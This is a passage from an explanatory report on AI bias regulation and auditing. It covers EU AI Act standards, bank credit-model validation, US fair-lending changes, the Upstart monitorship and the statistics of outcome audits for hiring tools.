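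Once a standard is cited, systems that comply with it gain a presumption of conformity with the legal requirements it covers. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this shifts the burden of proof to public authorities. A provider may demonstrate compliance in another way, but it loses that protection. If a vendor followed the standard but an authority thought its fairness measure was poor, the authority would have to show that the system breached the Act.

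The European Commission's *Draft standardisation request for the AI Act* notes that the presumption of conformity covers only the requirements that the standard covers. Each cited standard has an annex that matches its clauses to articles of the Act. A vendor that follows a quality management standard is presumed to meet the Act's quality management requirements, but it still has to show that it examined its data for bias.

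### The first standard is about the company

The first standard to gain this status is EN 18286, on quality management systems. Digital Policy Alert, a database that tracks digital regulation, records that CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026 and that its citation in the Official Journal took effect on 14 October. The *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps to produce, reports that the draft had failed its enquiry vote in January. It had too few national members in favour, both by number and when weighted by population, and it drew 1,288 comments.

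The committee had to write a new standard because the European Commission had rejected ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management systems, as a substitute. The Commission judged that its concept of risk and overall objective differ too much from the Act's. A vendor's ISO 42001 certificate is therefore not enough to show a bank that the vendor meets the Act's requirement for a quality management system.

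CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes the standard as requirements and guidance for setting up and maintaining a quality management system in any sector. The enquiry draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), gives more detail, though the committee has since revised it. It has clauses on staff competence, design, testing, data management, suppliers, changes to the system, monitoring after sale and incident reports. It defines "quality" as meeting regulatory requirements, and providers set their own measurable objectives for meeting them. Providers can verify that they have met a requirement by testing or by reviewing documents. For risks to fundamental rights, a definition in the draft says only that verification "can include" stronger methods, including consulting the people affected and testing in real-world conditions.

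Suppose an outside auditor certifies the vendor of the screening tool against this standard. The auditor can confirm that the vendor has a procedure for choosing a fairness measure, that a named person approved the choice, and that staff ran the tests and kept the results. The auditor could also certify a competitor whose tool finds 80% of the qualified people in one group and 60% in the other, provided the competitor had followed its procedures and given reasons for accepting the gap. An employer could not tell from the certificates which tool to buy. The employer should also check that the certificate covers the tool, because a management system applies only to the AI systems within its stated scope.

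Good procedures have an advantage over a good test result when a model changes. An employer can learn little from a March test about a model the vendor retrained in June, but a vendor with working procedures should have tested the new version and acted on any complaints. Certification is therefore useful evidence of how a company will handle problems, but weak evidence that its current model has none.

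Under the Commission's checklist for reviewing harmonised standards, requirements should concern the design and properties of a product, not the competence or resources of the company behind it. EN 18286 could hardly avoid being about the company, since Article 17 regulates the company. Requirements for the model itself have to come from the other standards.

### What the draft standard on bias asks for

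The committee opened its draft standard on bias, prEN 18283, for public comment in October 2026. By Napolitano's account, a provider following it would:

1. identify the groups at risk, starting from the grounds of discrimination in Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights;
2. choose a measure for each risk and justify the choice;
3. decide how much error to tolerate before running any tests;
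4. test the data and the system's output, and record all this in a "bias profile" within the technical documentation.

The Charter's list of protected grounds is longer than the one most auditors use. Besides sex, ethnic origin, age and disability, it includes language, birth and property. Including property may create difficulties for credit-scoring providers that consider applicants' assets.

For the screening tool, the vendor might choose equal opportunity as its measure and allow a gap of up to five percentage points between the groups. In the example the gap is zero, so the tool passes. A rival vendor with an identical tool might choose demographic parity with a minimum ratio of 0.8, and its tool would fail. According to the draft, providers can't optimise all the measures at once, and the draft seems to allow either choice if the provider can defend it.

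Article 9 already requires vendors to set thresholds in advance, which stops them from looking through a dozen measures and reporting the one on which their tool did best. But a vendor can set a tolerance of 20 points in advance, and an authority would then have to argue about whether 20 points was justified.

Napolitano also reports that the draft places the burden of proof on the system, so a test must show that it is acceptable. This matters most when the vendor has few records. In a conventional test for discrimination, a small sample rarely produces a statistically significant difference, and a vendor may present the lack of one as a pass. If the vendor must instead show that the gap is under five points, a small sample makes this harder, because the evidence would also be consistent with a larger gap.

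The draft is weaker on what happens after sale. It requires providers to test data and output but only recommends testing real-world outcomes. The provider of a hiring tool would have to examine its scores or rankings, but checking whom employers went on to interview would be optional. A tool could stay within its tolerance in the provider's tests and still contribute to a large gap in interview rates if recruiters read only the first page of results.

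*Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the summary from the German standards body DIN, broadly matches this account. It describes measures and requirements for assessing and treating bias from data or from the design of the algorithm. It doesn't mention tolerances or a bias profile, and the committee may still change both. It specifies that the draft covers bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". A lender that knows its model scores one group lower, but accepts this because the model predicts defaults better, could argue that the gap isn't unwanted. The duty to justify a measure for each group at risk ought to block this argument, but it isn't obvious how the two provisions fit together.

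Work on accuracy standards is further behind, or at least harder to follow. In February, ETUC's newsletter listed a draft on accuracy and robustness as the second part of prEN 18229, almost ready to go to the Commission. By July, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, listed three parts of prEN 18229, on logging, transparency and human oversight. The only European draft it listed with "accuracy" in the title was about computer vision. The committee may have moved the general material elsewhere, but a firm building a credit model can't easily tell which document will explain what "appropriate" accuracy means for it.

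For guidance on bias now, providers can use ISO/IEC TS 12791, which covers treating unwanted bias in classification and regression models. *Standardised bias?*, an article on the limits of Europe's standards bodies, points out that this is a technical specification, not a standard. Following it creates no presumption of conformity.

### Who writes the standards

Choosing between fairness measures means deciding whose mistakes matter most, and experts on a private committee are now writing the rules for that choice. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, argued that large technology companies were steering the committee towards permissive standards and outnumbered civil society representatives on it. In July 2025 the group complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions.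 The group wanted the standards bodies to publish their minutes and their experts' affiliations, and consultants to disclose their clients.

The European Commission replied in February 2026. Its officials attend the committee's meetings as observers and reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, but they don't write the standards. The Commission held no record of the experts' professional affiliations. It accepted that, under a 2024 ruling of the EU's Court of Justice, the public has a right to see harmonised standards that form part of EU law. But it argued that drafts and minutes have no legal effect and are not part of EU law, and that releasing them would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests. It also rejected applying its expert groups' conflict-of-interest rules to the committee, saying they would exclude AI providers and their expertise.

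CEN and CENELEC answered in an annex to that reply. Their rules limit working documents to the bodies taking part in the work, and their code of conduct restricts participants from revealing one another's identity or affiliation. The two organisations pointed to the public enquiry, a committee website and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers as evidence of openness.

The Commission responded to the charge of corporate dominance by citing a survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the committee's experts. According to ETUC's newsletter, 146 of 195 eligible participants responded, and they may not be representative. If everyone who didn't respond worked for industry, the share could be as low as 38%. The survey also doesn't show how much influence each side has. Charities usually can't pay an engineer to attend every drafting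 session, as companies can.

The European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the case on 25 November 2026. Her *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) found no maladministration. She accepted that the Commission holds the standards bodies to account and reviews the substance of their work, but she encouraged it to use the means it has to make them more transparent, and made several suggestions. In an earlier letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she had noted that the Court's 2024 ruling left open whether the public interest might also require disclosure of agendas, minutes and lists of participants. So no court has yet tested the Commission's legal position on drafts in this context.

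Transparency would help, although I would expect its effect on the bias standard to be modest.

A published list of affiliations would show who argued for a lenient tolerance, but the text would still let each provider choose the measure. Outsiders can influence the text more directly by commenting in the public enquiry, which anyone can do through a national standards body. The committee had to reconsider its draft of EN 18286 after a failed vote. Comments may have less effect this time. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* sets out emergency measures from October 2025 for the delayed AI standards. If the enquiry result is positive and the committee skips the formal vote, it will deal with the comments only in the standard's next version. If those measures apply to the bias draft, providers could gain a presumption of conformity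 from the text even if an equality body had made a sound objection to it during the enquiry.

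## What do banking rules add for credit models?

Banks were testing credit models long before the AI Act, because they lose money when they lend on bad scores. They have well-established ways to measure accuracy, while the Act lets providers choose their own. But bank supervisors developed these checks to keep banks solvent, and a model can pass them even if its scores are inaccurate for one group of applicants. US lenders use separate tests to look for discrimination, and the law behind those tests changed in 2026.

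### How a bank validates a scorecard

Model validation is a bank's own independent check that a model is sound and performs as intended. For example, a bank's analysts might build a scorecard for personal loans and hand the file to a validator in another department.

The validator starts with the design and the data. She checks that past borrowers resemble the people who will apply now, that "default" means the same thing throughout the records, and that the bank would have known every input at the time of the application. If the developers accidentally included information the bank recorded after a loan went bad, the model will do well in tests but fail in use. She might also notice that the bank has rarely lent in one part of the city. A validator worried about losses may just record this as a gap in the data, while one worried about discrimination would ask why the gap exists.

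Next she tests how well the score ranks borrowers. The usual measure is the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen borrower who repaid had a better score than a randomly chosen borrower who defaulted. Suppose three borrowers with scores of 720, 680 and 610 repaid, and two with scores of 640 and 590 defaulted. That makes six pairs of one borrower who repaid and one who defaulted. The borrower who repaid has the higher score in every pair except 610 against 640, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Many banks report the Gini coefficient, which is twice the AUC minus one, or 0.67 here. Random scores would have an AUC of about 0.5 and a Gini of about 0, and a perfect ranking would score 1 on both.

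The validator also checks calibration by comparing predicted with actual default rates, because a model can rank borrowers well and still misstate their risk. If every predicted risk of default were doubled, the order of the borrowers and the AUC would stay the same, but the bank would overcharge or refuse many good customers. Of 1,000 borrowers with a predicted risk of 5%, about 50 should default. If their defaults were unrelated, chance would normally keep the number between about 36 and 64, so if 80 default, the bank has probably been charging too little for the risk.

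Now suppose exactly 50 borrowers default, as the bank forecast. If 15 of the 500 women and 35 of the 500 men default, the default rate is 3% for women and 7% for men. The bank has priced the loans correctly for the group as a whole, but it has charged the women for more risk than they posed. The validator would discover this only by comparing the sexes, and she has little reason to do so when the bank's losses match its forecast.

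Back-testing repeats these comparisons over time. For example, the validator compares the model's predictions from January 2024 with what those borrowers had done by January 2026. Before launch, she can imitate this with an "out-of-time" test, in which developers build the model on older loans and test it on newer ones. Back-testing protects the bank against a model that described the past well but no longer works. It covers only approved borrowers, so it reveals little about refused applicants who would have repaid.

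Finally, someone has to be able to stop a bad model. The Federal Reserve called this "effective challenge" in its 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, and said it depends on incentives, competence and influence. A validator who reports to the head of lending, or whose objections the head of lending can ignore, may run every test correctly and still fail to stop a bad model.

### What US supervisors now expect

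SR 11-7 guided model risk management at banks for fifteen years. Banks and their service providers relied heavily on it, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). On 17 April 2026, the three federal bank supervisors replaced it with the guidance attached to the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* keeps largely the same method. Validation still consists of reviewing the design, comparing predictions with outcomes and monitoring the model in use. Banks should also validate models they buy, even if the vendor withholds the code, data or method. But the supervisors have said they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, though they can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

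The guidance also covers less than its title suggests. The supervisors expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they exclude generative AI and simple rules that have no statistical theory behind them. Under this definition, a points-based scorecard counts as a model, but a rule that automatically refuses anyone without a green card does not, even though that rule may affect who gets a loan far more than the scorecard. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the supervisor of national banks, says the agencies plan to ask for information on banks' use of AI.

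The supervisors now define model risk as the potential for adverse *financial* consequences, whereas their 2011 definition referred only to adverse consequences. The added word probably changes little in practice, since examiners have always cared mainly about losses, but it makes clear that the rules are concerned with financial losses. When a bank wrongly refuses a good applicant, it loses the profit on one loan, while the applicant may lose the chance to buy a car or start a business.

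### Capital models and the AI Act in Europe

EU rules for banks' internal models are binding. A bank needs its supervisor's permission to use its own estimates of default risk to calculate its required capital. For the largest euro-area banks, the supervisor is the European Central Bank (ECB). Under Article 174 of the Capital Requirements Regulation, the model must have good predictive power, use representative data and have no material biases. Article 185 requires the bank to compare predicted and actual default rates regularly for each grade of borrower.

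"Bias" in those rules means that an estimate is systematically too high or too low, because such an estimate would leave the bank with the wrong amount of capital. The scorecard that overstated the women's risk and understated the men's might have no material bias in this sense, because the two errors could cancel out.

According to the AI Act's recitals, a model is not high-risk when a bank uses it to calculate capital requirements, but the same model is high-risk when the bank uses it to judge a consumer's application. Banks will use many models for both purposes, since under the capital rules their internal ratings are supposed to play a real part in lending decisions. A bank can therefore reuse much of its validation file for the AI Act, though it will have to add comparisons between groups, which the capital rules do not require.

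Under the Act, a bank meets most of the quality management duties in Article 17 by following the governance rules that financial services law already imposes on it. The Act's own provisions still apply to risk management, monitoring after sale and incident reporting. A bank can also keep the technical documentation and logs with its existing records. It must still meet the requirements for the model, including checking the data for discriminatory bias. A credit bureau that isn't subject to those governance rules has to build the quality management system from scratch.

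The European Banking Authority (EBA), which writes detailed rules for EU banks, compared the Act with banking and payments law and reported to the European Commission in November 2025. It found no significant contradictions and concluded that the two sets of rules complement each other. Banks would need to make some effort to combine them, but the EBA saw no immediate need for new guidelines. Linklaters' *EU authorities weigh up impact of AI regulation on financial services* notes that the EBA focused on creditworthiness and credit scoring and described how financial services law already addresses key requirements of the Act.

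Banks may not yet do what the Act requires, even though banking rules don't contradict it. Under the EBA's 2020 guidelines on loan origination, banks should detect and prevent bias in credit decisions, but the guidelines don't specify how to measure bias or how much is acceptable. Linklaters reports that the ECB found only a few examples of firms effectively applying data management standards and adapting them to AI models. A bank that has struggled to document its data for one supervisor will probably struggle to show another that the data are free of discrimination.

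The national financial supervisors that will normally enforce the Act against banks will report anything relevant to a bank's soundness to the ECB. The supervisors' staff can read and challenge a validation report, which gives them an advantage over an authority that has never seen one. However, they have spent their careers looking for models that underestimate losses, and will rarely have worried about one that overestimates the risk of lending to a minority group.

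### Testing for discrimination without knowing anyone's race

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits lenders from discriminating by race, sex, age and several other characteristics. To test for racial gaps, a lender needs to know its applicants' race, but federal rules generally forbid lenders from asking about it, except for mortgages, where they must ask.

Lenders and their auditors therefore estimate applicants' race. The common method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, combines census data on surnames with data on where people live. In an invented example, 60% of people with a certain surname are white and 40% are Black. An applicant with that surname lives in a neighbourhood that is home to one in every 100,000 white Americans and three in every 100,000 Black Americans. Multiplying the surname shares by the neighbourhood rates gives 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for white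 and 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 for Black. The estimated probability that the applicant is Black is 1.2 / (0.6 + 1.2), or 67%. Testers can estimate sex from first names in a similar way.

These estimates are often wrong about individuals, and the errors affect the results for groups. Suppose a lender approves 50% of white applicants and 40% of Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.8. If a fifth of the people in each estimated group really belong to the other, and the mistakes are unrelated to creditworthiness, the tester will measure approval rates of 48% and 42% and a ratio of 0.875. If the mistakes are related to creditworthiness, they can distort the ratio in either direction. For example, the method tends to misclassify Black applicants in mostly white neighbourhoods, who may well have higher incomes than other Black applicants. Leaving them out of the Black group can make the gap look larger than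 it is. An impact ratio based on estimated race should come with a margin of error, especially if it is close to a threshold.

Lenders also have to give refused applicants specific reasons. For a points-based scorecard, a lender can compare the applicant's points on each item with a reference such as the average, and report the items on which the applicant fell furthest short. With a machine learning model, the lender needs an extra calculation to divide the score among the inputs, and different methods can produce different reasons. The notice may help an applicant find a mistake in their credit file, but it doesn't show whether the lender refused other people for the same reason more often than it should have.

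The most demanding part of fair-lending testing is the search for a less discriminatory alternative, another model that serves the lender's purpose with a smaller gap between groups. Developers can often build many models that are nearly equal in accuracy but approve different people. A lender that tries only one doesn't know how much of its gap it could have avoided.

### Disparate impact under Regulation B

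The legal reason to search for alternatives has become much weaker. In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) proposed removing disparate impact from Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) reports that the agency received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed. The CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* now states that the Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability. The agency did not list the duty to give reasons for refusal among its changes.

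The rule took effect in July 2026, and no court has yet decided whether it is lawful. Four organisations sued in Washington in May but did not ask the judge to suspend the rule, and Consumer Finance Monitor reports that written arguments will continue until 12 January 2027. It predicts that the losing side will appeal and that the Supreme Court may well side with the CFPB, because the Act lacks the wording that usually supports disparate-impact claims. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed a second case on 29 October.

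The plaintiffs in the first case complain that lenders now face different standards under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the Fair Housing Act, as Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Consumer Advocacy Groups and Other Plaintiffs Challenge CFPB's Regulation B* (2026) explains. Unless a court restores the old rule, a bank that finds a large racial gap in both its mortgage model and its car-loan model now has a federal legal reason to look for a fairer version of only the mortgage model.

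### Three years inside one lender's model

The most detailed public account of a search for alternatives comes from Upstart, whose machine learning models help banks and investors decide on consumer loans. The models predict whether borrowers will default or repay early, using information that includes where they studied. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that Upstart charged otherwise similar applicants more if they had attended colleges that mainly serve Black or Hispanic students. Upstart disputed the findings. That December, Upstart signed the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund's *Auditing Agreement* (2020) with the Fund and the Center, and Relman Colfax, a civil rights law firm, became Upstart's independent monitor.

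Upstart changed the model before any testing began. It switched from grouping colleges by their students' average admission test scores to grouping them by graduates' income. It also adjusted for colleges where at least 80% of students belong to one racial group. If graduates of such a college earned 10% more than the average for colleges of that type, Upstart would treat the college as 10% above the average for all colleges.

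The monitor's team, which included data scientists and statisticians, had data on real applicants and borrowers and enough information about Upstart's methods to train competing models. This was far more than an outside critic could expect. The team gave the parties a confidential report. The public version, Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2022), omits commercially sensitive details, including how Upstart calculates its main measure of error.

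The team first looked for proxies, inputs that predict default only or mainly because they reveal a protected characteristic. It found no evidence that any single input was a close proxy for race, national origin, sex or age. Some inputs were strong predictors of whether a borrower was 62 or older, but this did not seem to be why they predicted default. The team could not test the combinations of inputs that a machine learning model creates internally, and it warned that its method could not prove the model was free of proxies.

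The monitor then compared outcomes and investigated any group whose impact ratio was below 0.9, a stricter threshold than the four-fifths rule, if the gap was also statistically significant. Approvals for Black applicants failed this test in 2021 and again in early 2022. Women and Hispanic applicants also had lower approval rates in the 2022 figures, but their ratios were above 0.9. Black, Hispanic and female applicants also faced some gaps in interest rates, but these were below the monitor's threshold for practical significance.

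The team searched for alternative models because of the gap in approvals. It tried many combinations of Upstart's inputs, adjusted the settings that control how the model learns, and measured each resulting model's accuracy and racial gap. It rejected any alternative that would have created a significant new gap for another group. One alternative would probably have reduced the gap for Black applicants while still meeting Upstart's needs, but Upstart updated its model before the team finished the analysis. The monitor could only recommend that Upstart use the same methods on future versions.

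### How much accuracy should a fairer model cost?

Upstart adopted nearly all of the monitor's recommendations, including the 0.9 threshold, according to Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024). Upstart and the monitor never agreed on how accurate an alternative has to be.

A model's accuracy varies from one sample of borrowers to the next. Upstart divided its data into five parts, trained the model on four and tested it on the fifth, repeating this until it had tested on every part. From the spread of the results, the monitor calculated that the average error was uncertain by about 10 points in either direction. The monitor argued that since Upstart had been willing to use a model that might perform anywhere in that range, it should accept a fairer model whose average error fell within it.

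Upstart compared the two models directly on the same samples. If an alternative's error is four points higher on every sample, this method will show that the alternative is reliably worse. The alternative would pass under the monitor's method, because four points is well within the ordinary variation.

Upstart has the better statistical argument, because a small difference that appears on every sample is probably real. But a real difference can still be too small to matter to a lender, and the monitor had some evidence that this one was. In one experiment, the monitor trained a standard model and a fairer one on loans from before December 2018. The fairer model's error was 8.9 points higher on loans from the same period but only 0.4 points higher on loans from early 2019, and it did better than the standard model on two of the five parts of the newer data. The result is only suggestive, because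 the experiment used a simplified version of Upstart's model and the monitor had used later data to decide which inputs to remove.

The monitor's range is an awkward measure of what a business needs. Upstart normally uses at least 15 tests, which would shrink the range from about 10 points to about 5. A lender with more data could therefore reject more alternatives, even if its commercial needs were the same. The monitor noted that the difference did not affect its choice of alternative, and it prescribed no fixed number of tests. A better measure would be how much money the lost accuracy would cost. The monitor tried this too, and found that Upstart could expect to gain directly from a fairer model, but that its lenders and investors might be worse off, which could hurt Upstart later. If the model had only needed to predict default, and not early repayment, the alternative would have been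 practically indistinguishable from the original.

Some lenders decide in advance how much accuracy they will give up for an alternative model, for example a 5% fall in a standard measure, and use the same limit when deciding whether an ageing model needs rebuilding. This seems a fair way to test whether a lender's objection to losing accuracy is sincere, because a lender that tolerates such a decline as its model ages has little reason to reject the same decline when it would help Black applicants. Upstart answered that its business depends on offering investors the most accurate predictions possible. The monitor replied that lenders will rarely if ever adopt an alternative that has to match the original exactly, because developers have already tuned the original to do as well as possible on the chosen measure.

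Upstart later developed its own technique for reducing gaps, but the monitor did not validate it. The company planned to use the technique only when the impact ratio fell below 0.8, and to use a more traditional search when the ratio was between 0.8 and 0.9. In National Mortgage News' *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*, the company described the gap in approvals as "an industry-wide challenge driven by decades of racial inequities".

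Upstart's monitor found pricing gaps and judged them too small to pursue. When the monitorship ended, however, Upstart's head of government affairs said that the monitor had "confirmed our model does not lead to pricing disparities", as quoted in Protect Borrowers' *LDF, SBPC, and Upstart Announce Final Monitorship Report on AI* (2024). The joint announcement by Upstart and the two advocacy groups made the same mistake. The monitor also drew no conclusion about whether Upstart complied with the law, and did not examine its marketing or loan servicing.

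### What complaints and investigations uncovered

Upstart agreed to its examination, while Earnest, a student lender, faced one from the Massachusetts Attorney General and settled for $2.5 million in July 2025. According to National Law Review's *Massachusetts AG Settles Student Loan Lender AI-Based Fair Lending Violations*, the state alleged that Earnest had failed to test its AI models for discrimination and had poorly supervised the staff who overruled them. One model used the average default rate at an applicant's college, which the state said penalised Black and Hispanic applicants. Until 2023, Earnest also automatically refused applicants who were neither citizens nor green-card holders. The state also alleged that some refusal notices gave inaccurate reasons.

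A validator who measured only the AUC could have missed all of these problems. The average default rate at a college may well help predict default. The immigration rule was applied outside the statistical model, and an inaccurate notice doesn't change a score. The Attorney General found these problems by investigating the whole lending process, including manual decisions.

Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice concern applicants who wanted to know how a credit bureau had scored them. In *SCHUFA* (2023), a bank refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the weights as a trade secret and argued that the bank had made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision under EU data protection law if the lender "draws strongly"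 on it. Otherwise the applicant could not have learned how her score was calculated, since the bank did not know and SCHUFA would not tell her.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court ruled that she was entitled to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles actually used to reach her result. A complicated formula would not be enough, but an explanation of how different personal data would have changed the result might be. If the bureau claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much the applicant may see. An applicant can learn from such an explanation that the bureau has the wrong address or an old debt on file, but she would still need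 other people's results to find out whether the model underrates women.

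## What can records of past decisions show about bias?

Finding out whether a tool treats groups differently requires comparing many applicants' results. In an outcome audit, the auditor sorts the applicants in a log of past decisions by group and compares how often each group succeeded. The method is cheap because she doesn't need to see the tool's code or know how it works. The calculation takes minutes, but interpreting the result takes much longer.

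### From a decision log to a ratio

An auditor checking a screening tool against an employer's past records first has to decide who counts as an applicant and what "selected" means. Some people will have applied twice, or withdrawn before the tool scored them. "Selected" could mean that the tool passed an applicant or that a recruiter went on to interview them, and the two definitions can give different ratios between groups' selection rates. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines both terms for tools that select people. Everyone who applied or whom the employer considered for promotion counts as an applicant, and everyone who moves forward in the hiring process counts as selected.

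The auditor then attaches a group to each applicant, usually from a form that applicants can choose to fill in, and counts:

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 100 | 50% | 1.00 |
| B | 50 | 21 | 42% | 0.84 |

Among these 250 people, the ratio for group B is above four-fifths. But the employer probably wants to know whether the tool tends to favour group A, and therefore what will happen to next year's applicants.

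### How much of the gap could be chance?

If the tool had selected two more people from group B, the ratio would have been 0.92. With two fewer, it would have been 0.76. A 95% confidence interval gives a range of long-run ratios that are reasonably compatible with the log. A standard formula is:

interval = ratio × e^(±1.96 × S), where S = √(1/sB − 1/nB + 1/sA − 1/nA)

Here n is the number of applicants in a group, s is the number selected, and e is about 2.718. In the example, S = √(1/21 − 1/50 + 1/100 − 1/200) = 0.181. Multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.354, and e^0.354 is 1.425. Dividing 0.84 by 1.425 gives the lower end of the interval, 0.59, and multiplying them gives the upper end, 1.20. If the auditor repeated the calculation with many new sets of similar applicants, about 95% of the intervals would contain the tool's true ratio.

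The log is therefore compatible with a tool that selects people from group B at three-fifths of group A's rate, and with one that favours group B. Most of the uncertainty comes from the smaller group, so even with a million applicants from group A, the interval would still run from 0.61 to 1.16.

If the rates and the mix of applicants stayed the same, the employer would need about 1,000 applicants for the interval to exclude a ratio of 1. It would need about 13,000 to exclude a ratio below 0.8, and at 250 applicants a year that would take more than fifty years.

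One of DCWP's worked examples has the same ratio as the smaller log. The tool selects 170 of 390 Black applicants and 412 of 797 white applicants, which gives 0.84 with an interval from 0.74 to 0.96. Chance is an unlikely explanation for this gap, but the ratio still passes the four-fifths rule, as it did in the smaller log. New York's rule doesn't require auditors to publish an interval, and it uses the phrase "statistically significant bias audit" without defining it.

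The formula also assumes that each decision is a separate piece of evidence, but the same person may appear in a log many times. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) audits a public employment agency in Barcelona using about 497,000 entries, each pairing a candidate with a vacancy. If something in a candidate's profile puts the agency's staff off, they may reject that candidate for dozens of vacancies. An auditor who counts these rejections as independent will be too confident in the result.

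### When some applicants' group is unknown

If the tool also assessed 30 people who left the form blank, the auditor can't put them in either row of the table. New York's rule lets her leave them out of the ratios as long as the published summary includes their number.

Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much such people could matter. If x applicants have no recorded group, and all of them belong to the group the auditor is studying, then that group's true selection rate must satisfy:

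selected / (applicants + x) ≤ true rate ≤ (selected + x) / (applicants + x)

Dividing both ends by the highest group's rate gives a range for the ratio. In the example, if all 30 belong to group B, its selection rate lies between 21/80 (26%) and 51/80 (64%), so the ratio lies between 0.53 and 1.28. At the upper end, group A is the disadvantaged group, with an impact ratio of 0.78.

Unlike a confidence interval, this range won't shrink with more applicants if the same proportion leave the form blank. In DCWP's larger example, the tool also assessed 250 people whose sex or race was unknown. If all of them were Black, the ratio of 0.84 could be anywhere from 0.51 to 1.27, almost as wide as the range in the log with a tenth as many applicants.

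The people who left the form blank probably don't all belong to one group. A milder assumption is that they have the same mix as everyone else, which puts 24 of the 30 in group A and 6 in group B. If we hold group A's rate at 50%, as Gerchick and colleagues do, the ratio for group B lies between 0.75 and 0.96. In New York's published audits, this assumption lowered the share of ratios that could fall below 0.8 from 70% to 28%. Gerchick and colleagues preferred the wider range because earlier research suggested that people with missing data rarely resemble the rest. Applicants who expect discrimination, for example, may well be the ones who decline to answer.

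The auditor can narrow this range without assuming which group each of the 30 people belongs to, because the log normally shows whether they were selected. Suppose the tool selected 14 of them. In the worst case for group B, all 16 rejected people belong to it and none of the selected ones do, which gives a ratio of 0.60. In the best case, the reverse is true, which gives 1.18. This range is still wide, but it is narrower than the first, and the report needs only one more line. For this reason, Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors publish the selection rate of people whose group is unknown.

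A reader can calculate any of these ranges only if the auditor reports the missing data clearly. Galdón-Clavell reports that 24% of records in the Barcelona audit lack gender information. But the paper also lists more than 240,000 entries each for men and women, which leaves less than 4% of the 497,000 unaccounted for. Perhaps the first figure counts people and the second counts pairings, but the difference is large enough to change how much a reader should trust the gender results.

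### Small groups, overlapping groups and missing categories

An auditor who compares only men with women and white with Black applicants can miss a problem that affects Black women. New York's rule therefore also requires ratios for combinations of sex and race, and DCWP's examples use 14 such groups. In one example, an employer scores applicants for "culture fit", and the ratio is 0.82 for women as a whole but 0.33 for Asian women.

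But that example includes only 12 Asian women, 3 of whom scored well. The ratio also compares them with the most successful of 14 small groups, which may have been lucky. If a tool gave every applicant a 50% chance of selection, the most successful of 14 groups of 12 would typically have a selection rate of about 75%. A group with an ordinary rate of 50% would then have an impact ratio of 0.67. An auditor who publishes 14 ratios without intervals is almost certain to raise some false alarms.

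*What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (Tomar, 2025) shows how misleading such results can be without a baseline. Tomar tested several techniques for reducing bias in models trained on US census survey data. In 70% of the cases where a technique narrowed a gap by race or by sex, it also widened a gap between combined race-and-sex groups or lowered accuracy for the worst-served of those groups. But ordinary models that differed only in their random seed, which also changed the data they sampled, showed the same pattern 55% of the time. An auditor can build a similar baseline for a decision log by shuffling the group labels at random a few thousand times and recording the lowest ratio each time. If shuffled labels often produce a ratio as low as the real one, the real ratio is weak evidence of bias.

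New York's rule lets auditors leave out the ratio for any category that makes up less than 2% of the data, though they must justify the omission and publish the group's size and selection rate. This limit is reasonable in a log of 250 people, where it excludes groups of up to four, but in a log of 50,000 it allows an auditor to exclude a group of 900, which is large enough to be very informative. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) recommends that the city drop the exception, because it leaves out Native American and Pacific Islander applicants, whom the law is meant to protect. But a single decision can change a small group's ratio considerably. In another of DCWP's examples, the tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.79, and one more selection would have raised it to 0.90. A better rule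 would require the ratio for every group above a fixed number of people and, for smaller groups, either a ratio with an interval or results pooled from several years.

Records of past decisions can't reveal bias based on characteristics that nobody recorded. The New York audit covers only sex, race and ethnicity, so an employer could reject every applicant over 60 and still publish favorable ratios. Disability is even harder to audit because it includes many conditions that affect test results in different ways. A single ratio for all disabled applicants could look fine even if a timed video interview excluded most people with a stammer.

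### Pooling employers and jobs

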